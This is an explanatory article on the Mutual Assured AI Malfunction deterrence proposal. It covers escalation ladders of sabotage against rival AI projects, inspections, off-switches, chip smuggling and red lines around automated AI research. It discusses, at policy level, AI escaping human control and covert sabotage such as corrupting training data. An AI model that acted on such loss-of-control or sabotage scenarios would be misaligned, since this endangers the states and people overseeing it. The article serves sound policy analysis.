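# International cooperation in AI deterrence: remote datacenters, inspections and AI-assisted verification

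## The deterrence proposal and the measures meant to keep it stable

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state refrains from starting an AI project that threatens to dominate its rivals or escape human control because it expects those rivals to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) coined the name, which echoes the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper appeared on 7 March 2025 and was revised on 14 April. Its other two parts cover keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a country's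 own economy and armed forces.

According to the proposal, the standoff arises by itself but needs measures to keep it stable. Some of these measures, above all inspections, would require a state to cooperate with the rival whose datacenters it is threatening to wreck.

Talk of a race was already common in Washington when the paper came out. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubted that rivals would tolerate such a bid. The talk has continued since, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI, wins. They judge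 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This matters because a mutual standoff requires each state to suspect the other of making a bid.

### Why a rival would want to stop the project

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Building it would take a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most compute is in specialised chips in large datacenters. They think the most plausible route to superintelligence is through an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people.

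Hendrycks and Khoja rely on that distinction in their reply to two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had questioned whether any state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. They answer that a small lead is enough if the leader's research starts to run at machine speed, because the leader could then reach superintelligence before anyone else caught up. The gap between the two countries before a recursion is therefore a poor guide to how large it would be afterward.

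According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers every state if it loses control. Rivals have reason to interfere in either case, so they need not work out which is coming. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the paper, gives the example of China being close to building a self-improving superintelligence. American security would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, and the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

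Hendrycks and Khoja argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps even negating a rival's nuclear deterrent. They think assurances would not help much. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes.

All of this assumes that governments see the danger early enough to act. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they doubt that these precedents fully apply. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect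 a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear power has less reason to risk a strike. Still, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a strike. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a comparable decision would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign technology. That seems right, and it makes espionage and covert tampering quite believable. It gives less support to the claim that a president would order a missile strike on a datacenter in another nuclear-armed country.

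### Disabling an AI project, rung by rung

The proposal also depends on AI projects being vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think they are. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can access their information. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from staying ahead.

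Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. The first step is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data or hackers degrade the training process, so that the finished model is worse than its makers expected. If that fails, a state can move to open cyberattacks on the systems that cool a datacenter or supply its power. The next step is physical strikes on datacenters, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. The last is wider conflict, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "maiming attack" for an attack on a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to a missile strike.

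Escalating in steps has advantages for both sides. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical analysis by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that it gives the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes serious. The attacker can find out whether a weaker measure is enough and build a reputation for following through on its threats.

It is much less clear whether any of these steps would stop a determined developer. MIRI thinks most of them would only slow it down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice tampering, and even if they notice late, they can go back to the last good copy. A cyberattack that destroys hardware has to reach many machines, of different makes and under different operators, before someone cuts the power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges,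 probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. There is therefore a fairly good case that AI projects are easy to disrupt, but showing that they are easy to stop would require evidence about how long each kind of attack would set a project back.

### Denial, punishment and the comparison with nuclear weapons

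Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by making them expect to be worse off if they take it. Deterrence by denial convinces them that the action would probably fail, for example by arming an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment convinces them that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded, for example by threatening an aggressor with economic sanctions.

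MIRI classes sabotage of the AI project itself as denial, since the developer spends money on a superintelligence and does not get one. It classes the top rung of the ladder, which includes threats against non-AI assets, as punishment. Strategists often regard denial as the more stable and less escalatory of the two, but it works only if failure looks close to certain, so the doubts about delay matter here. A government that believed world dominance was at stake might accept a setback of a few months. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse, and MIRI expects that this would push MAIM towards punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

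Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers relied on punishment from the outset. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, set out the doctrine for the fiscal 1968 budget in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, defining "Assured Destruction" as the clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". Much of the memorandum is therefore about which American forces would survive. McNamara tested the planned forces against a Soviet first strike using every available weapon, then against heavier threats that the Soviet Union might build later, and recommended new submarine missiles so that enough would remain to retaliate.

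Under MAIM, a state must act while its rival's project is unfinished, because it may have nothing left to threaten with once the rival has a working superintelligence. The TIME op-ed blurred this point by warning that destabilising projects would provoke "retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja more carefully explain that MAIM rests on preemption, whereas MAD rests on retaliation. They liken this preemption to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They infer that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent regardless of who is responsible.

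Preemption, however, requires more from a state's intelligence services than retaliation, which responds to an attack that has already happened. A state that intends to strike first has to judge a project from outside while it is still under way, and may attack a harmless one or let a dangerous one finish.

Physical protection also affects nuclear and AI deterrence differently. McNamara saw the new Soviet missile silos, which were hardened and spread out, as a sign that Moscow wanted to protect its forces against an American first strike, and he advised American planners to take that interest into account. A country whose missiles can survive an attack has less need to fire them early in a crisis. But a hardened datacenter would take away the rival's means of interference, giving it a reason to attack before the hardening was finished. In this respect the datacenter is more like a missile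 defence, which threatens to make retaliation useless. Hendrycks and his co-authors draw the same parallel when they cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja also set MAIM a more modest goal than MAD. Nuclear deterrence has had to help prevent nuclear war for as long as nuclear weapons have existed. They hope MAIM can hold off a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until states move to a verifiable regime.

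### A default that needs maintenance

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. They say it doesn't need lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states share a recognition of their position. But they add that nuclear deterrence needed "deliberate maintenance", and that states should not leave AI deterrence to chance either.

These claims are consistent only if "default" is meant in a fairly weak sense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same regime under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and agrees that it may be the default if sabotage is easy enough. But it allows for two versions. In one, states actually escalate, using cyberattacks, corrupted models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of datacenters or chip supply chains. In the other, the threat alone leads countries to police themselves and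 avoid provocative projects. Both would count as MAIM by default, but only the second resembles the tense calm that the Cold War comparison suggests.

Hendrycks and Khoja call the default "unstructured preemption", which their proposals are meant to make more stable, and they concede that without cooperative measures rational states cannot avoid escalation. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Yet in the same essay they claim that the proposals increase stability whether or not states cooperate. They reason that a state which announces what it would attack, and how hard, gives its rival better information and pushes it towards less risky methods. A rival that pressed on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument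 that one-sided signalling is better than silence, but it does not show that signalling would keep two frightened states from attacking each other. Their remark about escalation suggests that they would not rely on it for that.

MIRI asked in April 2025 why, if the logic of deterrence already holds, nobody had observed threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

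The upkeep that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind comes to eight measures:

- A no-fortification understanding, under which states agree not to bury or harden their datacenters, would leave every large project open to attack and quiet rumours that a rival is about to put its own out of reach.
- A clear escalation ladder that both sides know in advance would make it harder to mistake a limited cyberattack for the opening of a war.
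- Action against chip smuggling would keep large stocks of compute from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats may not restrain.
- Better cyberattack options would let a state disable a dangerous project without firing missiles.
- Remote siting, the placing of large datacenters far from cities, would reduce the number of people whom a physical strike would kill.
- Transparency about AI projects, for which the authors cite the reconnaissance flights of the Open Skies Treaty, would help a state tell a bid for dominance from a datacenter that runs consumer services.
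- AI-assisted inspections would have an AI system examine code and activity at a rival's site and report only a short verdict, so that no human inspector sees the secrets.
- Joint off-switches would give states a shared means of shutting a project down.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with unilateral measures and mature into international verification. A government can improve its cyberattacks on its own, but a joint off-switch requires at least two willing states. It remains to be determined which of the other measures a state can supply alone, and how stable the standoff would be with only those.

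## Which measures need a rival's cooperation, and whether threats can obtain it

The table sorts the measures for keeping MAIM stable by what each requires from a rival. It includes spying, the lowest step of the escalation ladder, because inspections would replace some of the spying.

| What the rival must supply | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spying on AI projects; preparing cyberattacks | A state can do both in secret and against the rival's wishes. |
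| Belief, or similar steps of its own | Announcing the escalation ladder; remote siting; leaving one's own datacenters unhardened; publishing facts about one's own projects | A state can decide on these alone, but they steady the standoff only if the rival believes the signal or follows suit. |
| Agreement | A formal no-fortification understanding; joint action against chip smuggling | One side's restraint or policing achieves little if the other side does the opposite. |
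| Physical access or shared control | Inspections; AI inspectors; joint off-switches | The rival has to open secret sites or give up sole control of its machines. |

Spying is the easiest measure to start, and governments already do it, but it may reveal little. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, doubts that signals visible from outside a datacenter can show, on their own, whether its work is civilian or military, or whether it is authorised. Spies inside a company might learn more. But MIRI notes that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, so spies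 could not rely on the developers' expectations either.

Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats, because a rival must know about a prepared attack to be deterred by it, and once it knows, it will fix the vulnerability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better AI-driven monitoring could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects came to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

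A state can easily announce measures that depend on its rival believing or imitating it, but taking them alone may leave it worse off. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that Washington might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, however clearly Beijing had stated it. If only one country moves its datacenters away from its cities, it makes its own projects easier to attack, while the people living around the rival's datacenters still shield them. Leaving datacenters unhardened carries a similar risk. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy, though they call it risky. If one country took that advice while the other left its datacenters exposed, the exposed country would have given up its protection for nothing.

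A formal no-fortification understanding would deal with this by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, goes further and suggests that states which value the ability to disable each other's projects could agree to keep their compute centralised even if technology allowed them to scatter it. Such an agreement would require both governments to stay vulnerable on purpose, and each would want to know that the other was complying.

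Openness about AI projects falls between two rows of the table. A state can publish whatever it likes about its own datacenters, but a suspicious rival will discount claims it cannot check, and it needs access to the datacenters to check them.

### Mistaken attacks, with and without inspections

Inspections are among the hardest measures to obtain. They would also do the most to prevent mistaken attacks, because they address the hardest thing to learn from outside, which is how the machines are being used. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

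Suppose 5% of large AI projects are secretly running an intelligence recursion. Spying catches 70% of these dangerous projects but also raises false alarms about 20% of the harmless ones. Inspection catches 95% and raises false alarms about only 2%. Out of 10,000 projects, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are harmless, which gives the following results.

| Invented example, per 10,000 projects | Spying | Inspection |
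|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects caught | 350 | 475 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 150 | 25 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 190 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 16% | 71% |

The spies in this example are fairly competent, but harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a moderate error rate makes most of their alarms false.

Whether a state attacks on such evidence depends on which mistake it fears more. Suppose that missing a recursion is ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and that an attack always works. If p is the chance that a project is dangerous, the expected harm is 10p from waiting and 1 − p from attacking, so the state does better to attack when p is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The chance is higher than that after either kind of alarm, so a government that reasons this way would attack on its spies' reports even though it knows they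 are probably wrong.

A state relying on spying alone would needlessly attack 19% of all projects. With inspections, it would needlessly attack about 2% and miss fewer real cases of recursion. If a needless attack counts as one unit of harm and a missed recursion as ten, inspections reduce the total harm from 3,400 units to 440.

The result changes if a state considers a missed recursion less than about 5.4 times as bad as a needless attack, because an alarm from spies then no longer justifies attacking. One reason to put the ratio that low is Fearon's argument, in the same Perry World House volume, that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence and that the danger therefore does not warrant preemptive attacks. Mazarr likewise finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. For a government that thinks this way, spying is too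 weak a basis for carrying out the threat, and a rival that knows this has little to fear. An alarm from inspectors, however, would justify an attack even if a needless attack were twice as bad as a missed recursion. Inspections can therefore make a cautious state's threat more believable, as well as restrain an anxious state.

Inspections would also help in a crisis, when suspicion rises before any new evidence has come in. If the prior chance of a recursion is above about 21%, the state in the example will attack even when its spies have found nothing, because they miss too much for that to be reassuring. After a clean report from inspectors, it would attack only if the prior chance were above about 66%. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had this kind of situation in mind when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

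Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation. They add that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a frightened state can act on a false alarm whether or not its behaviour is called MAIM. It also means that MAIM offers little protection against mistaken attacks until it includes some form of access.

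The inspection figures may well be too generous. A state trying to hide a recursion would try to deceive the inspectors or run it at a site they did not know about. Brundage suggests reducing the risk from unknown sites by accounting for computing power. Chips can perform only so many operations per second, so auditors who know how many chips a country has can work out how much of its compute they have not seen in use. He calls this "dark compute". The aim would be to reduce it to an acceptable level, which requires a roughly correct count of the chips.

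### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches only briefly, as the cooperative counterpart of sabotage, just as verification is the counterpart of espionage. The usefulness of a switch would depend heavily on who could operate it. If both governments had to consent, it would help when a project had escaped its makers' control and everyone wanted it stopped. It would not help against a deliberate bid for dominance, because the state making the bid would refuse. If either government could act alone, the switch would work against such a bid, but it would also be a weapon. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, one side could use it to shut down computers that the other's economy relied on.

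Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, describes a more one-sided arrangement, in which countries that export advanced chips could require buyers to accept auditing and could remotely deactivate the chips if a buyer broke the rules or left the arrangement. He says the design would need care to avoid unacceptable risks to privacy and security. For now, the United States would control most such switches. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China has no comparable power over American datacenters, so Beijing would have reason to see remote deactivation as an American instrument of control.

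A state would also be tempted to overuse an off-switch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wrongly halting a project is only a hundredth as bad as missing a recursion. The state should then use the switch whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. In the earlier example, the chance is still 1.9% after spies find nothing, so a state relying on them would halt every large project its rival started. After an inspection that found nothing, the chance would be about 0.3%, and the state would leave the project running. An off-switch is less violent than a missile, but without inspections a rival would probably find it intolerable.

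### Threatening a rival into openness

No state can inspect a rival's datacenters without permission, so the proposal must include a reason for the rival to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of a maiming attack "gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures from ...". A state that fears an attack on its datacenters would let inspectors in to show that nothing there warrants one.

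MIRI objected in April 2025 that using threats to obtain inspections is circular. To threaten an attack for crossing a red line, a state must be able to tell when its rival has crossed it. If the red line is a secret recursion, the state may be unable to tell without the inspections that the threat was meant to obtain.

MIRI sees a possible solution in threatening something other than the suspected project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. A state could then punish a refusal of inspections, which is easy to observe, without first proving that a recursion is under way. But MIRI is wary of this solution because such threats appear to be unprecedented and it expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail. It also warns that openness obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

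Domestic politics would make giving in harder still. Wildeford and Delaney think opponents could call an American president weak for negotiating under a Chinese threat, even if a settlement were in the country's interest. They also point out that a threatened state can threaten back. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government that tried to force inspections through sabotage would be taking a considerable risk.

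Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply rests on their expectation that unilateral deterrence will lead to verification. Espionage gives a state some visibility, and the ability to sabotage gives it some leverage. They think states would prefer mutual visibility to a race that each side treats as a national emergency, but that nobody will hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason. Deterrence would provide that reason, as well as a way to enforce an agreement. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt that no one can enforce.

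This answers the strict form of the circularity objection, which holds only if spying reveals nothing at all. In the invented example, an alarm from spies raises the chance of a recursion from 5% to 16%. That may be too little to justify bombing a datacenter, but it is plenty to justify asking to see inside one. The state can then learn something from the response.

How much a state learns by demanding an inspection depends on how innocent states respond. Suppose a state with a secret recursion always refuses inspectors. If half of the states with harmless projects refuse too, out of pride or to protect commercial and military secrets, then a refusal after a spying alarm raises the chance of a recursion only to 27%. If only one in ten of them refuses, the chance rises to 65%. A demand for inspection is therefore most informative when innocent states have little to lose by accepting. An AI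 inspector that reported only a short verdict would give them less to lose, and this may matter more than the severity of the threat.

Time is a more serious problem for the reply. MIRI worries that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. But even on their timetable, a guilty state could agree in principle to inspections and then argue for months about the details. The two sides would need to have the arrangements in place before anyone suspected a recursion, when a threat to attack is hardest to believe because no project yet looks dangerous enough to justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that transparency would let states commit themselves to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. That is a good reason to want inspections early, but it does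 not explain how threats would get a rival to accept them at that stage.

Threats may also make a rival more secretive. Mazarr shares this concern and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but he thinks promises could lead to further confidence-building. If he is right, a state might get a better view of its rival's projects by dropping the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on the state getting a better view by keeping it. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no state has yet tried to obtain AI inspections through threats or promises.

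Some forms of pressure avoid the circle without involving attacks. An exporter can withhold chips from a country that refuses audits without knowing what is happening inside that country's datacenters. In the Perry World House volume, Brundage proposes making access to next-generation chips, chip design tools and large-scale cloud computing conditional on meeting agreed standards, which auditors would check. If a state refused, tariffs, financial restrictions and embargoes could follow. He reserves the threat of military action for extreme cases and would have a coalition of compliant states make it. He distinguishes this threat from a preemptive strike because it is tied to the violation of well-defined standards, whereas preemption arises partly because no such standards exist. Withholding chips looks like a better first step than sabotage, but it works only while the country cannot get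 them some other way.

### Chip smuggling

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals should be able to agree on stopping chip smuggling. They compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb. No great power wants terrorists to obtain either. On this reasoning, China should guard its chips in its own interest.

But much of the smuggling that investigators have uncovered supplies China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of the country's total.

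The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with a median of about 530,000, and another from the number and size of sellers inside China, with a median of about 700,000. Both rely heavily on guesses about what investigators missed. But the documented allegations alone come to nearly 300,000, so the conclusion that smuggling is substantial does not depend on these estimates.

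Beijing has limited reason to stop this trade. Selling the chips is legal within China, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a Californian businessman with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. Trade statistics suggest some chips pass openly through Chinese customs. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

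Washington has therefore looked for help elsewhere. American officials visited the Singaporean company Megaspeed with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. By November 2026 the United States had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, but had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Such cooperation can make smuggling more expensive. But it is directed against one of the two main rivals, so it does little to create the shared control that MAIM's proponents want.

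A system that tracked chips well enough to keep them from terrorists would also show where the smuggled chips in China were, and American officials could use the records to cut off the suppliers. By joining it, Beijing would help enforce an embargo against itself. Easing the embargo might reduce this conflict. The United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell some of its older chips to China, and Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes the company as arguing that progress at Huawei has removed the need to smuggle. American officials evidently disagree. They told Bloomberg that China had already smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, enough to fill dozens of datacenters under construction in the west of the country.

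For MAIM, the greater harm from smuggling is that it weakens verification. Smuggled chips are probably missing from the records auditors would use to estimate how much compute they had not seen. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled compute is comparable to the whole stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. The chips are probably spread among many buyers, so the estimate doesn't show that a secret project of that size exists, but inspectors could approve every declared datacenter in China without ruling one out. Paper checks would not be enough to find it. Engadget describes how smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off genuine Nvidia products and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers.

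An agreement could avoid this problem by counting chips regardless of how a country obtained them. China could then declare its smuggled hardware without exposing its suppliers, and inspectors would have a more complete total. The United States would have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, and China would have to believe that promise.

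## Arguments over red lines and clear escalation steps

Inspectors can report a violation only if both governments have agreed on what counts as one. Under MAIM, this means agreeing on a red line, the act or level of AI development that a state declares or implies would trigger a maiming attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, and write that each side's readiness to attack must be "common knowledge".

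Common knowledge is a demanding standard. A fact is common knowledge between two governments when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and each knows that the other knows this too. For red lines and escalation steps to meet that standard, Washington and Beijing would both have to know what would provoke an attack and how far the response would go, and each would have to be confident that the other had understood.

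### Why an announcement is not enough

In the TIME op-ed, Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that the United States must make its position on destabilising projects clear. Suppose Washington announces that it will sabotage any Chinese project that begins an intelligence recursion. Beijing takes this for a speech aimed at American voters and carries on. Washington assumes Beijing understood, so it sees open defiance and responds more harshly than it would to an honest mistake. Repeating the announcement would not help, because only Beijing can correct Washington's mistaken view of what Beijing believes. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the two governments trust each other too little for such a correction to be easy.

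Wrong guesses about a rival's beliefs could start a conflict even when neither side is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes a spiral of preemption. Each state expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it decides to attack first. The spiral is less automatic than it sounds, since a rival that lost its datacenters could still retaliate with its missiles or hackers. But it shows why a state needs to know what its rival believes as well as what its rival is building.

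An announced threat also does nothing to reassure the rival. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) draws on Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped American nuclear strategy. Schelling argued that a threat deters only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. A Chinese laboratory would need some reason to think that American hackers would leave it alone if it stayed below the American red line.

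Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary dated 13 March 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its own AI development loses essentially what it would lose in a maiming attack, its AI programme. If the state would lose the same thing by obeying a threat as by defying it, it may as well defy the threat and risk the attack.

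This objection is strongest against a broad red line. If the line forbids only a recursion, a state that complies keeps the rest of its AI industry, whereas an attack on its datacenters could destroy much of that as well. A state therefore gives up less by complying with a narrow line. Both sides must also be able to recognise the line, or the complying state will not know which of its projects are safe from attack.

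### Steps that work only in secret

The lower steps of the escalation ladder are the hardest to clarify, because warning a target about covert sabotage or a prepared cyberattack helps it protect itself. If a state promised to corrupt training data once a project passed a certain point, the developer would know when to start looking for corrupted data. By contrast, a government can describe the missile strikes it would consider without making them much easier to stop.

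A vaguer warning reveals less, but it also leaves the rival less certain how far the response would go. Covert sabotage is low on the escalation ladder because it is supposed to do limited harm, but engineers who find malicious code in their training software still cannot tell whether it is the whole response or preparation for something larger.

A state could avoid part of this problem by announcing limits on its response instead of its methods. For example, it might promise never to use missiles against a project in which people still direct the research, and leave its covert options unstated. That would keep its methods secret while ruling out the worst response to an ambiguous case. The promise's value would depend on whether the rival believed it during a crisis.

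### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI tests MAIM against a checklist of seven conditions, which it bases partly on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. | AI advances in small steps, and general progress brings dangerous abilities with it. |
| The deterring state can monitor the line. | Even developers struggle to foresee what their models will be able to do. |
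| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly. | The proposal does not define a "destabilizing" project precisely. |
| The deterring state is believably able to carry out its threat. | Sabotage may only delay a project. |
| The deterring state is believably willing to carry it out. | Open attacks risk a wider conflict. |
| The threat outweighs what the rival stands to gain. | The rival may expect to gain lasting dominance. |
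| The rival responds to costs and benefits. | Fear of losing the race may overcome its caution. |

MIRI considers the lack of effective, clear and monitorable red lines to be MAIM's main flaw. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, warns of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. Unlike a nuclear launch, the automation of AI research can happen gradually. An AI company can hand over a little more of its research to machines every month, with no single month's change giving its rival an obvious reason to attack.

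Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, would give a rival more time. But a model that is unusually good at programming is also likely to be useful for AI research, even if its makers only wanted to sell a programming assistant. This line would therefore restrict much ordinary commercial development, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope to leave alone. MIRI adds that models can improve considerably after their main training, through further training or software that helps them carry out long tasks. A model might therefore pass an inspection and become dangerous later.

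MIRI would rather draw red lines around chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute, which are easier to see from outside, though it accepts that restricting them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A limit on compute would be easy to explain and fairly easy to monitor, but a developer with better algorithms might reach the forbidden result without exceeding the limit. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

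### Where automated research becomes a recursion

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes the intelligence recursion as a red line, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, expects a recursion to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. By late 2026, AI companies had published enough about their research to show how such a line might work in practice.

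OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

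Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase in these figures may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. A foreign government monitoring the figures would have to determine how much of any rise came from more capable AI rather than from staff trusting it with more work.

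People still do much of the thinking behind new AI models. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of those researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

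Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did less work than humans in June, but by the time of the company's September announcement were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour. The agents still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

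On a literal reading of Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, OpenAI had not begun a recursion, because people were still directing the research. The definition is fairly easy to apply in 2026, which counts in its favour, but it will become harder to apply as people's role shrinks. A company could also keep a few people in the process just so that its research never became "fully autonomous".

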